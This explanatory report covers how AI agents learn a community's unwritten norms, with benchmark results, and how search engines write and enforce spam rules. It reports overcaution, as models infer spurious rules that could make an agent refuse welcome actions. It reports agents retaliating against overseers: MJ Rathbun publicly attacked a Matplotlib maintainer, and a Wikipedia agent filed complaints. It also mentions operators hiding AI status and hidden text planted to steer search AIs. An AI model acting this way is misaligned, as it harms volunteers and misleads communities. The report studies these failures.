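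An agent on a real forum could harmlessly copy a regular's favourite joke, but it could cause problems by assuming it has a regular's privileges. If members let someone who has answered questions for twenty years mention their own book, a shop's agent might conclude that everyone may advertise.

The experiment covers only one newcomer joining a community whose norm never changes and whose members always enforce it. The norms concern only wording, and all the questions come from one exam-style test. Most of the models were small, so the strongest agents of late 2026 may perform better.

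### A café with a hidden norm

*NormGym*, from November 2026, tests larger models and lets the newcomer see other agents' sanctions as well as its own. The newcomer moves around a grid that represents a place such as a café. It has a simple task, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and shares the space with simulated characters who have their own tasks. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies to all of them. Some norms restrict where agents may go, such as a ban on leaving by the left door. Others set when to move, what shape a queue takes, or which seats belong to people with orange shirts.

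Agents are physically able to break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone appears on any character that does. At least one of the simulated characters breaks the norm regularly, so the newcomer has violations to learn from. It has 200 steps to explore, and at each step it writes down what it thinks the norm is. Li and colleagues then fix its final belief and test it in new episodes where the shortest route breaks the norm, so it cannot comply by luck. The agent succeeds if it completes the task without breaking the norm.

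| Newcomer | Success in the familiar layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0% to 3.3% | 0% to 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The tasks themselves were easy for the leading models, and Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals in the familiar layout. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success, so its main difficulty was discovering it. The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it isn't an average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm, and the researchers reported only the best attempt at each.

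Li and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a model's beliefs improved most after it broke the norm itself, less after it saw another character break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, but the models kept breaking the norm after that. Human participants mostly reported learning by watching others, or by both watching others and making mistakes themselves.

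In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that it had to keep its distance from characters in other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other characters make 173 moves that would have broken this supposed norm, all without a penalty. It revised this inference only when it received a penalty itself.

The set-up may exaggerate this weakness. According to the paper's appendix, a model's memory covered the last ten steps plus up to five older steps at which it was penalised, so its own violations stayed in memory longer than other characters' good behaviour. But memory can't explain the example. The 173 moves in 56 steps are an average of about 30 every ten steps, so the model's memory held plenty of contrary evidence that it didn't use.

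The strongest models also inferred norms that did not exist. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the separate rules were spurious, such as rules to avoid areas that nobody had declared off limits. On a forum, an agent like this might refuse to do things that members would welcome.

GPT-5.6 Sol was better at ignoring irrelevant behaviour than the debate results suggest. Li and colleagues took eight norms that it had mastered and gave all the other characters an unrelated habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of a queueing rule. The test covered only eight norms, all of which the model already handled well, so the result only partly offsets the finding of Wynn and colleagues.

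Training helped little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best method rewarded the model both for choosing permitted actions and for judging whether other characters' actions were permitted. This raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, or 7 of the 51 test episodes. The model still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might gain more from the same training, but the researchers didn't test one.

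Norms are in most ways harder to infer in a real forum than in this café. Members disagree, their norms change, and a sanction may arrive days late or consist of nobody replying. But forum members also explain themselves, and a model can easily understand a reply such as "please don't post shop links here" even if it can't interpret 173 silent moves.

### Who pays for the lessons

If agents learn mainly from their own violations, the community has to put up with them. A moderator has to notice each offending post, remove it and perhaps explain why. Other members have to read it in the meantime, and some may leave.

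An agent that learns from removals would also have to break a norm many times. If moderators catch 10.5% of violations, an agent commits nine or ten on average by its first removal. If 200 shops each run an agent, the agents would make about 1,900 unwelcome posts in total to learn one norm each. The removal rate comes from macro norms on Reddit, so the rate on a hobby forum could be quite different. Downvotes and irritated replies would teach the agents sooner, and moderators may watch new accounts more closely. But the total still grows with the number of agents unless they share what they learn.

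A developer could record each correction an agent receives on a forum and give it to every agent that visits the same forum. Then the agents of all 200 shops could learn from one shop's mistake. The developer would have to check the corrections, because a hostile member could "correct" an agent with a rule that doesn't exist.

### Ways to lower the cost

Observing a community before posting puts almost no burden on it. The experiments suggest that agents learn little from watching behaviour but can learn more from reading explanations. Before its first reply, the shop's agent could search the forum for words such as "shop link", "advertising" and "bot", and look for threads in which a moderator explains a decision. In these threads the moderator states the norm in plain language, which is better evidence than any number of posts that have not been removed. However, an old thread may be out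 of date, and some norms have never been discussed.

Asking a moderator gives the agent the most reliable answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's jump from 44.0% to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm suggests how much a direct answer can help. But asking takes up a volunteer's time, and 200 agents asking the same question would be a nuisance. The agent should therefore search first, ask one specific question, and save the answer. It also has to wait for the reply and not treat silence as permission.

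Starting small limits the damage that a mistake can do. Some communities recommend it to people. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, for example, advises newcomers to begin with small contributions that they fully understand. An agent could post one answer and wait a few days before posting the next. But it shouldn't treat a post that stays up as strong evidence that it followed the community's norms, because moderators overlook most violations.

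When an agent discloses that it is an agent, moderators know which norms to apply and whom to contact, but the agent doesn't learn what the norms are. Some communities ask for this disclosure, including the developers of Wagtail, a tool for managing websites. Wagtail's *Guidance for AI-led contributions* gives contributors a sample sentence saying that AI helped write the code and that they have checked it themselves.

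An agent doesn't gain permission to act on a platform by disclosing that it is an AI. According to ForkLog, the agent that edited Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist admitted to being an AI as soon as a volunteer contacted it, but it was blocked anyway. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. Gizmodo adds that editors had identified the agent before Wikipedia adopted its stricter policy on AI. But Wikipedia already had a written rule about bots, and the agent could have applied for approval before its first edit.

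An honest agent may therefore lose its access sooner than one that pretends to be human, which gives operators a reason to hide that their agents are AI. ForkLog quotes a comment on the case saying it was lucky that this bot operated openly, because others have an interest in not revealing themselves. Wynn and colleagues warn that models that easily pick up unspoken conventions could also use them to deceive a community. As agents get better at fitting in, communities depend more on them to disclose that they are AI.

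The easiest sensible approach for the shop is to combine these methods. The agent reads the relevant threads, the owner asks the moderators about anything still unclear, and the agent then posts a single labelled answer and waits for reactions.

### The dispute at Matplotlib

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh turned down code from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own over long periods. Its task was to speed up Matplotlib by replacing one function with faster alternatives. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes the agent's first attempt, a script that mechanically replaced all 52 uses of the function in 20 files. The project's automatic tests failed almost at once, because the replacement didn't work for every shape of data. In the description of its submission, posted from its account on the code-sharing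 site GitHub, the agent limited the change to "specific safe occurrences" (crabby-rathbun, 2026).

After Shambaugh closed the submission, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison recounts that the agent then replied to the closure with a link to the post. Nobody has shown how much of this a person directed. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment.

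Some of the relevant expectations were in writing. The July 2025 version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* called for "authentic engagement" and warned against posting a language model's output as comments. The maintainers expected anyone who used AI as an aid to understand the proposed changes fully and be able to explain them. They also advised newcomers to look at existing discussions first. By November, the development version of the guide had a firmer instruction not to post such output as comments.

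The July section on AI did not mention agents that submit code on their own, and it did not reserve beginners' tasks for people. Reserving them was a custom that the label "Good first issue" didn't spell out. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had spent more time describing and measuring the improvement for beginners than he would have spent making the change himself. He also describes a general policy of requiring a human in the loop for new code, which reduces the burden on volunteer reviewers.

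The agent could have learned that the project was not accepting AI contributions for this task. In his reply to the agent, Shambaugh pointed to the discussion of the task and wrote that the guide or the comments would have led it to that conclusion. Asking would also have worked, since he told the agent that the maintainers were happy to explain their decisions. But OpenClaw's default instructions, which Shambaugh quotes, encourage an agent to "be resourceful before asking". Starting small would not have helped, because the community wanted to keep small tasks like this one for people.

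The agent's worst mistake was misreading the sanction. It noticed that Shambaugh had rejected its work, but it blamed prejudice and overlooked the purpose of the task. This was a failure of normative competence, and it led the agent to publicly attack a volunteer over a closed submission. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post without the full discussion. The Wikipedia agent reacted similarly. According to The Wikipedian, it filed a conduct complaint against human editors, and 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that it wrote several blog posts about its ban.

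The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile and too machine-dependent, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone. A draft policy for UltraPlot, another plotting library, makes the custom behind the label explicit: "Good first issues must be written by humans."

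## How search engines write and enforce their spam rules

Search engines publish what they forbid but not how they detect it, so website owners have worked under partly hidden rules for more than twenty years. These rules apply to the fifty product pages that the railway shop's agent publishes on the shop's own site. The written part is much easier to learn than the customs of a small forum. Google's spam policies are on one public page, which in late November 2026 described sixteen practices, most of them with examples.

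### Rules that depend on purpose

Google defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or for manipulating its search systems into featuring content prominently. Many of the specific policies depend on the site owner's purpose. For example, scaled content abuse means generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users", and link spam means creating links primarily to manipulate rankings.

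The same technique can therefore be harmless or forbidden. A page may keep text behind a tab that opens when a visitor clicks it, but it may not contain white text on a white background for search engines to read. A shop may pay another site for a link, as long as the link has a tag that stops it from counting towards the shop's ranking.

Rules about purpose are hard to evade. If Google banned only white text on a white background, spammers would switch to very pale grey text. But Google can't observe purpose and has to infer it from the pages. Motives are also usually mixed, since almost every shop owner wants both to help customers and to rank well. For one policy, on third-party content that reputable sites host, Google lists factors that its reviewers may consider, but adds that no single factor is necessary or sufficient.

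Google's examples of scaled content abuse aren't complete either. It introduces them with "include, but aren't limited to", and reserves the right to act against any spam practice it detects. The 2024 version had nearly the same clause. An agent that finds no example matching its plan therefore hasn't shown that the plan is allowed. It also has to ask whether the pages would help the people who visit them.

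A few rules apply regardless of purpose. Google forbids automated queries to its search engine without its express permission, and gives checking rankings as an example. If the shop's owner has the agent search Google every morning to see where the shop appears, the agent breaks this rule. The owner can get similar information from Search Console, Google's free service for site owners. The rule also seems to cover an agent that opens Google in a browser to look up one part number, though Google may not care about a single search.

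### How the written rules have grown

In the early 2000s, Google's public guidelines were a short list of warnings against tricks such as hidden text and doorway pages. Its internal guidelines for the people it pays to rate the quality of search results were more explicit. The search marketer Aaron Wall read leaked copies from 2003, 2005 and 2007, and complained in Search Engine Land's *One Day You’re Optimized, The Next Day You’re A Spammer*, a column from about 2008, that they were clearer than the guidelines for site owners. The test in the 2007 edition was to ignore a page's copied text, advertisements and links to other pages, and ask whether anything of value remained.

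The same edition told raters not to label song lyrics as spam, because lyrics have no central source and a rater can't tell who copied whom. Wall thought Google tolerated lyrics sites only because it had nothing better to show, and that many of them would become spam, even with their pages unchanged, as soon as Google licensed lyrics itself.

Google has since brought the public text up to date. It added several policies on new tactics in 2024, according to Google's *Annex 1* (2026), a submission to the UK's competition regulator. That September it rewrote the page to focus on tactics and added that a site can lose its ranking just for trying to circumvent the policies, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies* (2024).

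Google's *Latest documentation updates* lists further changes in 2026. On April 13, Google banned "back button hijacking", in which a site stops visitors from returning to the previous page. The next day, it announced that reviewers may use spam reports from the public to take action against a site, so a competitor's complaint can now lead a reviewer to check the shop's pages. Google called this a clarification, although its stated reason was that it "may now" use the reports this way.

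On May 15, Google extended its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. Gizmodo's *Google’s spam policies now apply to attempts to manipulate AI* notes that the definition had not mentioned AI before. Google called this a clarification too, and its reservation clause presumably already allowed it to act against such attempts. The agent may write a clear comparison of controllers in the hope that Google's AI will quote it, but it may not hide text in the page that tells the AI to recommend the shop. The one sentence about AI answers doesn't settle whether an article on the ten best railway shops may put its own publisher first.

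### When fifty product pages are spam

The policies don't define "many", so fifty pages are not automatically safe or forbidden. The table shows how Google's wording would probably apply to different versions of the job.

| What the agent publishes | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One page for each of fifty parts in stock, with the shop's own photographs, measurements and fitting advice | Allowed | Each page helps a buyer choose |
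| Fifty pages about one controller, each naming a different town and leading to the same order page | Doorway abuse | Google lists pages that target cities and funnel visitors to one page |
| Fifty pages of other sites' articles that the agent has reworded | Scaled content abuse | The pages are unoriginal and add little or no value |
| Fifty pages with another merchant's descriptions and links that earn the shop a commission | Thin affiliation | The shop has copied the descriptions and added nothing |
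| Fifty pages for parts in stock, with the manufacturer's descriptions unchanged | Unclear | The text is copied, but visitors can see a price and buy the part |

Google's definition of scaled content abuse covers unoriginal content "no matter how it's created", so the same rule applies to people and AI agents. An agent can write fifty useful product pages without breaking it, but fifty unoriginal town pages break it even if a person typed them out.

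The raters' test from 2007 helps with the last row. Without the manufacturer's text, each page still has the price, stock level and order button a buyer needs, so the pages probably pass. The agent could make them safer by asking the owner for something only the shop knows, such as which old locomotives each part fits. If the shop stocks one wheel in twelve diameters, one page with a menu of sizes is better than twelve pages that differ by one number, because Google's examples of doorway abuse include substantially similar pages that are more like search results than a browsable catalogue.

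The agent also has evidence about purpose that Google lacks, because it has the owner's instructions. "Put the new stock online" is an ordinary request, but "Make a page for every town so we come up everywhere" fits the definition of doorway abuse fairly closely. An agent can therefore apply the written rule more accurately than Google's systems, which can assess only the finished pages. However, those systems determine how the pages rank, and they may classify fifty legitimate pages built from one template as spam.

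### Manual actions and algorithmic demotions

Google enforces its policies in two ways, and they leave an owner in very different positions. A manual action is a penalty that a human reviewer at the search engine applies to a page or site. Suppose a reviewer decides that the shop's town pages are doorways. According to Google's *Manual actions report*, the case then proceeds as follows:

1. Google notifies the owner through Search Console. The notice names the type of violation and gives a pattern of affected addresses, such as everything in the folder `/towns/`, though not every page in the folder is necessarily affected. The pages rank lower or disappear from the results.
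2. The owner fixes the problem on every affected page. Fixing only some of them doesn't bring a partial return.
3. The owner files a reconsideration request that explains the problem, describes the repairs and documents the outcome. For thin content, Google wants examples of bad pages removed and good ones added.
4. Google reviews the request, usually within several days or weeks, and lifts the penalty if it finds that the site now complies.

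This is a reasonable procedure, but an owner who hasn't registered the site with Search Console won't see the notice, and neither will an agent that publishes the pages in one session and never returns. An agent doing this work should therefore ask whether the owner has registered and tell them where Google's messages will arrive.

An algorithmic demotion is a drop in search ranking caused by an automated system. The site's owner normally gets no notice, as Danny Sullivan explained in Search Engine Land's *Google Charts “Manual Actions” Against Spam In Search For First Time* in 2013. The owner can only change the site and hope that Google's systems detect the change. Later that year, Google restricted reconsideration requests to sites with a manual action, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Before that, owners had been filing them for algorithmic demotions.

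Google now advises owners whose sites drop in search results after a spam update to review its spam policies. Changes may help if Google's systems detect "over a period of months" that the site complies. If the update cancelled the effect of spammy links, the owner can't regain the undeserved benefit those links gave the site.

A site owner may see only that search traffic has fallen. A spam system may have flagged the pages, but a competitor may also have improved or customers may have lost interest in the subject. Google publishes the dates of its larger updates, so the owner can check whether the fall coincides with one. This check may not help much when updates follow each other closely, as in late 2026. Google started a spam update covering all languages in September (Southern, 2026, *Google Rolls Out September 2026 Spam Update Globally*) and completed it in October (Schwartz, 2026,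 *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*). A core update, which is a broad change to how Google ranks pages, followed in November. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) explains how owners can use Search Console to find the templated folders that lost visibility in the core update.

Suppose the shop put its fifty pages online in September and had lost half its visitors by December. Search Console could show the owner that visits to the product folder had fallen, but without a manual action it wouldn't show why. The owner could shorten the descriptions, merge some pages or replace the photographs, but if each change takes months to show an effect, they can test only a few explanations a year.

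### The scale of enforcement

The two best-known automated systems date from the early 2010s. Google launched the first, which the industry came to call Panda, in February 2011 to target low-quality sites, including ones that copied others or added little value for users. Google reported that it affected 11.8% of queries (*Finding more high-quality sites in search*, 2011). Panda was mainly a response to criticism of content farms, which mass-produced shallow articles to attract searchers, according to Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history*. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all its English-language users and, in some clear cases, began using data on which sites users had blocked. These additions affected about 2% of US queries.

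Penguin followed in 2012 and targeted artificial links. Version 2.0 affected about 2.3% of US English queries enough for a regular user to notice (Cutts, 2013, *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today*). Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam, added a form for reporting spam sites that Penguin had missed. A commenter asked for a form to report "collateral damage".

These percentages are shares of searches whose results changed, not of sites Google demoted. Demoting one large site can change the results of thousands of searches, so nobody can work out from the 11.8% how many owners lost traffic or how many of them deserved to.

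Manual actions are easier to count, because each normally produces a message. Google sent more than 4.3 million of these messages in 2015, according to its *How we fought webspam in 2015* (2016). Search Engine Land's *Google* reports over 9 million messages about web spam for 2016. Google reported more than 6 million for 2017 (*How we fought webspam*, 2018) and about 4.3 million for 2019 (Google, 2020). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sent 2.9 Million Manual Webspam Actions In 2020* (2021) reports a fall to 2.9 million in 2020. Google does not seem to have published a count for any later year.

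Some of the work described as "manual" may have been automated. The 2015 figure works out to about 500 messages an hour, day and night, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Webspam Report* (2016) suggests that notices to owners of hacked sites may have been partly automated. Few recipients seem to have appealed. Google received about 5,000 reconsideration requests a week in 2013, or 260,000 a year, roughly equal to 6% of the messages it sent in 2015, though the comparison is loose because the years differ. Many of those who didn't appeal were probably spammers who abandoned the site and started another, but some may have been honest owners who never saw the message.

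Google explained the fall to 2.9 million by saying that its algorithms were already dealing with many of the problems, so the fall doesn't mean that Google had become more lenient. The algorithms had handled the vast majority of spam as early as 2015. Google (2022) then reported that SpamBrain, an AI system it had launched in 2018, identified nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020. As automatic detection improves, however, more cases move from reviewers to algorithms, and the site owners in those cases lose the notice and the right to ask for reconsideration.

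### Why Google keeps its detection rules secret

A search engine can't measure quality directly. In *Annex 1*, Google explains that it uses signals such as the text on a page and the links between sites as proxies, and that site owners can manipulate these, for instance by buying links. Publishing a threshold would make manipulation much easier. If Google announced that it flags any site that adds more than forty near-identical pages a day, spammers would add up to forty. Google would then have to lower the limit, and each reduction would catch more honest shops. The Twitter employee who refused to reveal that platform's limits made the same argument.

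Google has also made this argument to regulators and courts. Google (2026) warned the UK regulator that some third-party proposals could expose its systems to manipulation. In its appeal against a US antitrust ruling, it argues that sharing search data would weaken its defences against spam, according to Stan Ventures' *Google Appeals Search Ruling Over Data Disclosure Risks*. Google has a commercial interest in this argument because the same data would help its competitors, but the argument may still be right.

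The usual objection to secrecy is that it also leaves honest site owners guessing. An owner whose traffic has fallen might, for example, delete forty useful pages in case the site had too many. Publishers told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Google gives too little notice and information about changes to its ranking algorithm, and offers no effective way to raise concerns. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) concludes that this undermines trust, may deter investment and imposes avoidable costs.

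Secrecy may even hurt honest owners more than spammers. A spammer can run a hundred disposable sites, vary one feature at a time and see which sites disappear, but the railway shop's owner has only one site and can't risk losing it in an experiment.

The argument for secrecy is convincing for thresholds, but much weaker for explanations after Google acts against a site. Google already tells the recipients of manual actions, many of them spammers, which policy they broke and roughly where. It could tell site owners the same about algorithmic demotions. Immediate, precise notices would let spammers test pages in batches until they found the threshold, but Google could reduce this risk by delaying the notices or naming only the policy.

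### What regulators require

The CMA has imposed new duties on Google that take effect in the UK on December 17, 2026. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must give at least 30 business days' notice of a ranking change that publishers can act on, and 15 for other significant changes that it can explain. It must also give substantive answers to reconsideration requests and provide a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually excluded from its index. The regulator's proposal allowed for secrecy by limiting disclosure where it would undermine legitimate aims, according to *The UK digital markets regime in action*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys.

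The right to a substantive answer covers only manual actions. After an algorithmic change, publishers can complain about its effect on a market, and Google must pass the details to the CMA if at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days. A shop that an algorithm has demoted by mistake still cannot appeal individually.

The EU's Digital Services Act may not help website owners much either. The Act gives many of its rights to "recipients of the service", and Microsoft, in its report on Bing under the Act, doesn't count the owners of indexed websites as recipients.

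Since July 2026, Tennessee has let small businesses with up to 50 employees demand a response from a search engine they believe has "blacklisted" them, which includes reducing a site's visibility, according to Search Engine Journal. The search engine has five business days to explain and justify its action and describe how to appeal, according to Momentic's *Google publishes guidelines for small businesses in Tennessee*. If it fails to respond, the business can sue.

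This could cover algorithmic demotions, but the owner has to notice the drop in ranking and ask about it, because legislators dropped an earlier requirement to notify businesses automatically. A search engine might try to satisfy the law by answering that its systems had reassessed the site, which would leave the owner no better informed.

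## Legitimate sites that search engines penalized

An owner who doesn't know why a site has fallen in Google's results still has to decide what to change. Matt Haughey, the founder of the discussion site MetaFilter, spent at least eighteen months in this position.

### MetaFilter and the wrong repair

On November 17, 2012, the site's question-and-answer section, Ask MetaFilter, lost 40% of its traffic overnight. The section had grown since 2006 mainly through visitors from Google, and its revenue fell with the traffic. According to Search Engine Land's *On MetaFilter Being Penalized By Google*, Haughey was asked about a manual action and didn't report any notice of one. That points to an algorithmic demotion.

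Haughey looked for explanations online, read that too many advertisements might be to blame, and removed some. Traffic stayed level for several months and then fell further. By 2014 the site was running at a loss, and Haughey laid off three moderators. He wrote that the site was still breaking whatever "hidden law" it had broken.

In his Search Engine Land article, Danny Sullivan compared the date of the fall with the dates of Google's known updates. The update to Top Heavy, Google's system for demoting pages with too many advertisements, came well before MetaFilter's fall. The nearest update to Penguin, which targeted artificial links, was on October 5, six weeks too early. Panda seemed the best match for the content, because an automated system can classify short answers to readers' questions as thin. But the fall came between two Panda updates, the second on November 21.

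If Sullivan's reasoning is right, Haughey didn't need to remove advertisements. An archived page from 2011 carried five, and a page from 2014 carried three. If every advertisement earned the same, losing 40% of the visitors and then two of the five advertisements would have left the section with 36% of its old revenue. The real loss was probably smaller, since readers may click more on the advertisements that remain, but removing the other two clearly cost the site money it was already short of.

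Haughey then came across a second misleading clue when other site owners began asking MetaFilter to remove links to their pages, because Google had told them the links were "inorganic". Haughey investigated and found long-standing members who had linked to a product while answering a question, such as where to find crawlspace vent covers. Sullivan thought it more likely that Google objected to how the other owners had collected links, and MetaFilter's traffic had fallen long before the requests arrived. Haughey could easily have concluded instead that Google distrusted MetaFilter's links, and deleted years of useful advice.

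Sullivan suspected a false positive, but nobody outside Google could confirm it. He also warned that small businesses that protest their innocence often turn out to have bought links; he had spent several hours on one such case the week before. Nobody seems to have found anything similar at MetaFilter, which had six full-time moderators to remove spam, but good moderation doesn't prove that its pages deserved their old rankings.

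After about eighteen months, Haughey did get help from a senior Google employee, Matt Cutts of the spam team. Cutts said publicly that he had been discussing the problem with Haughey for about a week. When Sullivan wrote, neither of them had published the advice, and the layoffs had already been announced. Most site owners with the same problem would never have heard from Cutts.

### Rap Genius and other known offenders

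Rap Genius, a song lyrics site, broke the rules and recovered much faster. It had offered to tweet bloggers' posts if they added links to its lyrics. The arrangement became public on Christmas Eve 2013, and Cutts said that Google would investigate. The next day, Rap Genius no longer appeared on the first page of results even for its own name. It worked to get the links removed, and Google lifted the penalty after ten days, according to MarTech's *10 Big Brands That Were Penalized By Google*.

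Rap Genius knew why it had been penalized and how to fix it, because both the offence and the remedy were public. Other well-known offenders also recovered within months, as the table shows, but SearchKing, a small search engine, did not.

| Site | Offence | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| BMW's German site, 2006 | Showing search engines different pages from the ones visitors saw | 3 days |
| Rap Genius, 2013 | Tweets in exchange for links | 10 days |
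| Interflora, 2013 | Probably paid links in advertorials | 11 days |
| Overstock, 2011 | Discounts in exchange for links | 2 months |
| JC Penney, 2011 | Paid links | 90 days |
| SearchKing, 2002 | Backing a market for links | More than 3 years |

Clear information alone doesn't explain these recoveries. MarTech suggests that BMW's site returned in three days partly because people who searched for BMW expected to find it, and its absence made Google look bad. SearchKing had no such advantage, but it also sued Google, so its long wait may have had other causes. MarTech chose these cases for their famous names, so they don't show how long an obscure offender waits.

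Even after receiving a notice, a site's owner may not know what the search engine penalized. In April 2013 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received a message that Google had applied a manual action "to your site". Mozilla had to ask in Google's public help forum to learn that the penalty affected only a single page of spam that users had posted. The BBC had asked in the same forum a month earlier and learned that Google had penalized one article for suspicious links pointing to it, but Google's public reply didn't identify the article.

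### Independent publishers after the helpful content update

In September 2023, Google updated an automated system that was supposed to favour pages written for people over pages written to attract searchers. Many independent publishers lost most of their search traffic afterwards. Like MetaFilter, they had no manual action to appeal.

About a year later, Google invited around 20 of them to a meeting it called the Web Creator Summit. According to PPC Land, several participants reported that Google's engineers knew little about the business of running a website, and that one product manager had only recently learned the meaning of "HCU", the publishers' usual abbreviation for the update. Google acknowledged that its algorithm had unintentionally ruined good sites, but it offered neither compensation nor a faster way to recover. Some participants later said that Google had ignored them since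 the meeting.

These accounts come from people who lost their livelihoods, and Google might describe the meeting differently. If they are accurate, the publishers got an admission that the system had made mistakes, which Haughey did not, but it didn't help them. One reason may be that an automated ranking contains no individual decision to withdraw, whereas a reviewer can quickly lift a manual action. To restore one wrongly demoted site, Google has to change a system that ranks every other site too, or make an exception that thousands of other owners will also request.

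### A rule that changed within months

Google's site reputation policy was written down and reviewers enforced it with manual actions, so publishers had more information about it, but they still struggled to follow it.

The policy targets what the search industry calls parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of the site it appears on. A company that sells payday loans can therefore pay a respected newspaper to host its page, and the page will rank better than it would on the company's own site. As early as 2005, the WordPress project hosted pages for an outside company that wanted higher rankings, and Google penalised the project for two days.

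Google announced the policy on March 5, 2024, and began enforcing it two months later. *Google search change hits publisher Black Friday e-commerce revenue* (Tobitt, 2024) reports that the first version covered third-party pages published to manipulate rankings "with little or no first-party oversight or involvement." In May, Google penalized hundreds of voucher-code sections, according to Barry Adams, a search consultant who works with news publishers. A newspaper that wanted to keep its vouchers could reasonably conclude that it should supervise them closely or produce them itself.

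Google removed that way out on November 19. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explained that the company had reviewed many business arrangements between publishers and their partners, and that "no amount of first-party involvement" changed the third-party nature of the content or made it fair to exploit the host's ranking. The new wording took effect the same day, ten days before Black Friday, when shopping sections earn much of their income. Search consultants soon listed Forbes Advisor, CNN Underscored and the Wall Street Journal's Buy Side among the sections affected.

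Adams had mixed feelings about the penalties. Some publishers had leased whole sections to partners who filled them with cheap articles, and he thought the web was better off without those in search results. But Google had also penalized articles by writers whom the publishers employed directly and who had often used the products they described. Adams thought these articles didn't break even the new rule and merely resembled the ones that did. Google's reviewers may have known things about the contracts that Adams didn't, and Google had warned that it would not simply accept a site's own account of who produced its content.

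### How publishers responded

*Google's site reputation abuse policy* (Reeves, 2025) collects anonymous reports from members of the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body that Reeves runs. One member ended its contracts with voucher companies as soon as Google announced the policy, and brought all the work in-house. Google penalised the voucher section anyway, and its traffic never recovered. The report can't be checked because it is anonymous, and a trade body has an incentive to pick its worst case. But the member's response was sensible given the policy's March text, which no longer applied by November.

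Other publishers cancelled or restructured their agreements with freelancers, though the policy didn't require it. Google counted freelancers as third parties, but it also stated that freelance articles alone don't violate the policy, and that a violation requires an attempt to exploit the host's ranking. According to Reeves, the publishers didn't know whether Google tracked the proportion of freelance work on a site, or how long they had to keep to a given proportion before Google considered it normal. They were adjusting their hiring to a detection rule they had partly guessed at, and Google may never have measured any such proportion.

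Some obvious repairs could also make things worse. An owner whose voucher section had received a manual action might try moving it to a different folder. Google warned in its December 2024 Q&A that this didn't solve the problem and might look like an attempt to evade the policy, which could lead to wider penalties. Moving the section to a new domain with no reputation was much safer, as long as the owner didn't redirect visitors there from the old address. Hiding the pages from search engines was also a valid repair, but the penalty stayed in place until the owner explained the change to Google. An agent told to "fix this" could therefore harm the site by moving the folder.

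In January 2025, Reeves (2025) told a UK inquiry in *Submission from Association of Online Publishers (AOP)* that Google had treated publishers with identical practices differently, and that those who wanted to appeal found only an automated button.

Google's other systems added to the confusion. Google said in its November announcement that it also tries to identify sections that differ starkly from the rest of a site, and ranks them as if they were standalone sites. A section can lose traffic this way without breaking any rule, and Google doesn't consider the loss a demotion. To the site's owner, the loss looks much like a penalty unless they check for a notice. This may be why News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) called the enforcement "opaque" and "algorithmic", although reviewers imposed the penalties by hand.

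### The European case

Penalties reached German sites in January 2025 (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025). ActMeraki, a German media company, and several associations of European publishers complained to the European Commission. On November 13, 2025, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy*, explains that the Act requires Google to apply fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions to both businesses' access to its search engine and their ranking. The Commission was concerned that Google's policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", quoted in JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025).

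Google replied the same day in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam*, arguing that readers who find a loan offer on a respected site believe they are dealing with that site, when they are really dealing with whoever paid for the page. It said that if it tolerated this, companies could buy a ranking instead of earning one, and those that refused to would lose out. Google added that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

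This is a strong argument, and some of Google's usual critics accept it. Robi Buckley, a co-founder of the independent publisher GRV Media, told Tobitt that large publishers had been making money from reviews of products that nobody had reviewed, while following looser rules than everyone else. Even Reeves agrees that the practice is a problem and that Google needs some policy against it. The publishers have a better complaint about how Google enforced the rule, because even a fair ban on renting out a reputation can do damage if honest publishers can't tell what counts as renting.

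Both sides also had money at stake. Publishers earned commissions from the penalised sections. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the complainants, alleged that Google had launched its own voucher services in the affected markets directly after penalising its rivals.

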